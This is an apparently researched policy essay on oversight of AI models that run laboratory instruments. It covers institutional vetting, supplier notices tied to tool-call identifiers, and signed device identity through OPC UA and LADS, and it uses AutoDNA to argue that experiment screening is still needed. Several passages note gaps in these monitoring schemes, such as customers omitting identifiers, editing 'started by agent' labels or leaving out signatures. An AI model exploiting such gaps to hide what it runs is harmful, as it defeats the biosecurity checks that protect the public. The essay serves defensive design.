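In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that research institutions vouch for their own researchers and take responsibility for vetting them, much as banks must check their customers to prevent money laundering. A university has more to lose than an individual student does. The proposal covers AI tools for designing proteins and predicting their structure. Feldman and colleagues argue that filters suit biology poorly because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. They would keep some screening of outputs and also look for behaviour that does not fit a user's declared research.

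Extending this to equipment would be a small step. A university's biosafety officer can inspect the robot in person, which no developer can do. If the officer signed a false statement, the developer could withdraw access from the whole university, so the university would have a reason to check the officer's statements.

Independent scientists and small companies may have no institution to vouch for them. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter tries to limit this problem by making access stricter for riskier tools and by weighing security against fair access. On that principle, a school with a food-dye robot should only need to fill in a form.

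#### Contracts and laws

Laboratories that apply to the preview of Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) already tell Anthropic, in effect, that they have equipment to connect, since few would apply otherwise. Anthropic's announcement of the standard doesn't mention any requirement for laboratories to list the instruments they connect.

A developer's contract binds only its own customers, so a laboratory that doesn't want to identify itself can switch to another developer. A law could apply the same requirement to every developer's customers and impose a fine for false answers. Several existing laws require laboratories or manufacturers to disclose information, but for other purposes.

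The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers AI-based safety functions for the first time. According to The Next Web, an MHS file that limits a robotic arm's speed might count as such a function. For high-risk categories, manufacturers could no longer declare compliance themselves. The regulation concerns whether the arm could injure someone, regardless of what biological material is in the tubes.

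Other laws concern the biology. In the EU and Britain, a laboratory must notify the authorities before it first uses its premises to work with genetically modified microorganisms. In the United States, a laboratory must register before it holds pathogens or toxins on a federal list. A European laboratory that made bacteria glow with green fluorescent protein would have to notify the authorities, whatever software it used. Neither rule would cover the school's dye robot. The notices go to governments, so Anthropic would not learn from them that Claude was running the equipment.

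Legislators writing a law on connected instruments would have to define laboratory equipment clearly enough to settle whether a networked incubator or a pH meter counts. They would also have to decide who should receive the declaration when a laboratory runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

### Notices from suppliers and instruments

Suppose a scientist asks Claude to order the gene for green fluorescent protein, and Claude gives the tool only the number of a saved design. Anthropic does not receive the sequence. The supplier does, but it may not know that a model placed the order. A notice could connect the two:

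1. Claude's tool call carries an identifier, as tool calls already do.
2. The customer's software sends that identifier to the supplier with the order.
3. The supplier informs Anthropic that the call with this identifier produced an order for synthetic DNA.
4. Anthropic finds the account and applies its biological safeguards more carefully to the rest of the work.

This is a hypothetical design. The notice would not need to contain the sequence, and Anthropic would only need to keep a list of identifiers and accounts. Because manufacturing DNA takes days, the notice could arrive before the supplier ships anything.

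The supplier can confirm that an order exists, but it depends on the customer to disclose that a model was involved. If the customer's software leaves out the identifier, the order looks like one from a person. A false notice could get an innocent customer's account restricted, but a supplier has little reason to send one. It has more reason to withhold a real one, since customers with confidential projects might move to a competitor that did not report them.

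The notice may also be less useful for DNA orders than it seems, because the supplier has the sequence and the buyer's details and can usually judge the order better than Anthropic can. The notice would mainly help Anthropic decide what further assistance to give, for example if the scientist later asked Claude how to get the gene into bacteria.

Remote laboratories could send notices more easily because they know their customers well. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* quotes Tessa Alexanian's observation that a new customer does something more like "establish a client relationship" than open an account. It also describes a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 helped direct thousands of protein-making experiments at the biotechnology company Ginkgo. OpenAI needed no notice because it was a partner in the work. A remote laboratory could ask each new client which model,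 if any, will submit the client's experiments, and the contract could allow the laboratory to inform the model's developer.

An instrument could send a notice too. The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) gives equipment from different manufacturers a common way to describe itself and report its work. According to the OPC Foundation's *General information on LADS and OPC UA*, the record of a finished run includes who or what started it, the program used and the samples. If a laboratory gave its AI agent a separate login, this record could distinguish the agent's runs from the staff's.

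The record stays in the laboratory unless someone sends it on. The easiest way to get it to the developer is to include it in the result of the tool call, which normally returns to the model anyway. The server for a plate reader could add "real instrument, started by agent" to its measurements, much as the PyLabRobot server already marks simulated results. But whoever controls the server can edit that label, so the developer is again relying on the customer.

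### How a plate reader could prove what it is

A digital signature can remove some of that reliance. It uses a pair of numbers called keys. A device keeps its private key secret and signs messages with it, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A certificate is a file that links a public key to a name, signed by someone who vouches for the link.

The OPC Foundation, a non-profit organisation, publishes OPC UA, the industrial communication standard on which LADS is built. OPC Foundation's *Identities* specifies what a device needs in order to prove its origin, and OPC Foundation's *Device Authentication* explains how its owner's software checks the proof. For a plate reader, the process would work like this:

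1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the reader a private key and a certificate. The certificate contains a unique product identifier, such as `urn:example.com:plate-reader:snr-1234`.
2. The manufacturer also issues a "ticket", a signed document with the same identifier. The buyer may receive it separately or get it from the reader itself.
3. When the laboratory connects the reader to its network, a program called a registrar reads the certificate and looks for the matching ticket.
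4. The registrar checks that an authority it already trusts signed the ticket, and then uses the ticket to check the certificate.
5. The registrar opens a secure connection that works only if the reader holds the private key. A device with a copied certificate but no key would fail at this point.
6. The registrar gives the reader a new certificate, which the laboratory uses to set up the reader's software.

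In this approach, the manufacturer vouches for the device. Faking an identity would be much harder than faking a description, because someone would have to obtain the private key or persuade a trusted authority to sign a false statement. A manufacturer that signed carelessly would undermine confidence in all its instruments.

The protection depends on how well each party does its part. The specification recommends, but does not require, that manufacturers keep the key in a protected chip. The registrar may skip the check for cancelled certificates if the manufacturer has provided no way to do it, but must log the omission. Laboratory equipment can also outlast its manufacturer. OPC Foundation's *Ticket Semantics* allows for this by letting anyone in the chain of physical control, such as a company that builds the reader into a larger machine, add a signature to the ticket.

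This scheme only recently became an international standard. The IEC, which sets standards for electrical equipment, published *OPC unified architecture* (2026) in January. Many plate readers already in laboratories predate it and will have no such key.

#### Getting the proof to the developer

The OPC Foundation's process brings a device onto its owner's network. Using it to inform an AI developer is a design possibility and would need some additions. Before the first measurement, the developer's system could put a random number into the tool call. The server would pass the number to the reader, the reader would sign it, and the signature would return with the result:

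```json
{
  "device": "plate reader",
  "simulated": false,
  "challenge": "7f3a91",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The developer's software would check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The random number has to be new each time, or a saved answer would pass. Ordinary software should check the signature rather than a language model, because the check requires an exact calculation. The reader would also need a separate certificate for signing, since the OPC Foundation restricts use of the long-lived factory certificate to when a device joins a network.

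A signature on the random number alone would show that a genuine reader was present, but not that it had produced the measurements. If the reader also signed the measurements, a developer could reliably tell a real run from a student's simulation.

The certificate could also reveal more than a developer needs to apply biological safeguards. For example, a serial number might identify the laboratory that bought the plate reader. The manufacturer could instead issue a certificate that identifies the device only as a plate reader.

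A developer could infer almost nothing from a missing signature. A weather lookup and a centrifuge from 2012 both lack one, and someone who wanted to hide an instrument could leave its signature out. Signed identity would therefore work best if laboratories chose to provide it in return for a benefit. For example, a developer might interrupt fewer routine measurements from a signed plate reader at a university it had already checked.

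### Whether MHS or SiLA could carry a signature

A model already reads the MHS reference file, but laboratories can write much of it in their own words, so it is currently closer to a customer's declaration than to proof. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no details of authentication, driver integrity or audit logs. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that, at launch, Anthropic had not published the standard's format or said who would govern it.

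Anthropic is still developing MHS, so adding a signature now would disrupt fewer users than adding one later. Manufacturers such as Tecan and QIAGEN are already adding or testing support for MHS. A manufacturer could sign the part of the file that it knows to be true, such as the type of device and what it can measure, and leave the laboratory's notes unsigned. The developer could then trust the words "plate reader" without trusting a note such as "used for teaching".

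SiLA, the older standard for connecting laboratory instruments, already has a place for similar information. CETONI's *SiLA 2 Add-on* explains that a SiLA server usually represents one device and can report fixed properties such as its serial number. However, the device's own software supplies the number. A tool from UniteLabs, which makes laboratory connection software, generates a "self-signed" certificate for a SiLA server, so the certificate provides no outside confirmation of the server's identity.

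A self-signed certificate keeps outsiders from reading the traffic. EPICS's *OPC UA Security Concepts*, the documentation for a scientific control system, explains that it is less useful for identification because the other side must either decide whether to trust each certificate individually or accept them all. A laboratory with 12 instruments could check each certificate by hand, but a developer with thousands of customers could not.

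| | MHS | SiLA | LADS with OPC UA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the device | Functions, settings and safety limits | Commands and properties, such as a serial number | Nameplate, parts, calibration and programs |
| Who vouches for it | Whoever writes the driver and notes | The server itself, with UniteLabs' tool | The manufacturer, if the device supports signed identity |
| How the developer would receive it | The model reads the file | The MCP server passes it on | The MCP server passes it on |

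LADS and OPC UA are closest to having the necessary parts, because LADS describes the instrument and OPC UA can authenticate it. They could also suit automated laboratories that combine several devices. Under the OPC Foundation's scheme, a company that builds a liquid handler, an arm and a plate reader into one machine can give the whole machine its own identity. An MCP server would still have to send this information to the model, and someone would have to persuade developers to check it.

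### What AutoDNA shows about knowing the instrument

Even if all these measures worked and a developer received a signed, accurate list of the instruments its model was using, the developer still would not know whether the experiment was dangerous. One example is AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that Wu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) summarises the work. A user types a request in ordinary language, and AI agents plan a molecular biology experiment and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA, then sequenced the DNA to recover the message. In another, it improved a method for synthesising DNA.

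AutoDNA simulates the instrument code its agents write before running it on real equipment. Turner says this might catch, for example, an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. The simulation checks whether the experiment will run properly, so a harmful experiment with correct code would pass. Such an experiment could also stay within every safety limit in an MHS driver.

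James Zou made this distinction in a commentary on the study, writing that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity". He recommended screening proposed experiments before a laboratory runs them. Identifying the instruments cannot replace that screening, because the same machines can write a harmless message in DNA or make a sequence that a biosecurity specialist would want to examine. Safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough on their own, according to the Frontier Model Forum's brief.

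Researchers also disagree about how much human oversight such a laboratory needs. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks worried that a user could set up an AutoDNA experiment and then lose track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory itself would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to pause a run.

AutoDNA does not show that a beginner can now do dangerous work. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. As Turner notes, the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, without cells or animals, and the study did not measure how much the system would help a novice.

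Developers could still use signed identity to tell when to require the screening that Zou recommends. Before a model sent its first command to a verified DNA synthesiser, the developer could require the full experimental plan, including the sequence, and have a biological classifier check it. Turner argues that evaluations should test the complete system, with agents that can take actions, to find out whether screening stops prohibited experiments before they run.
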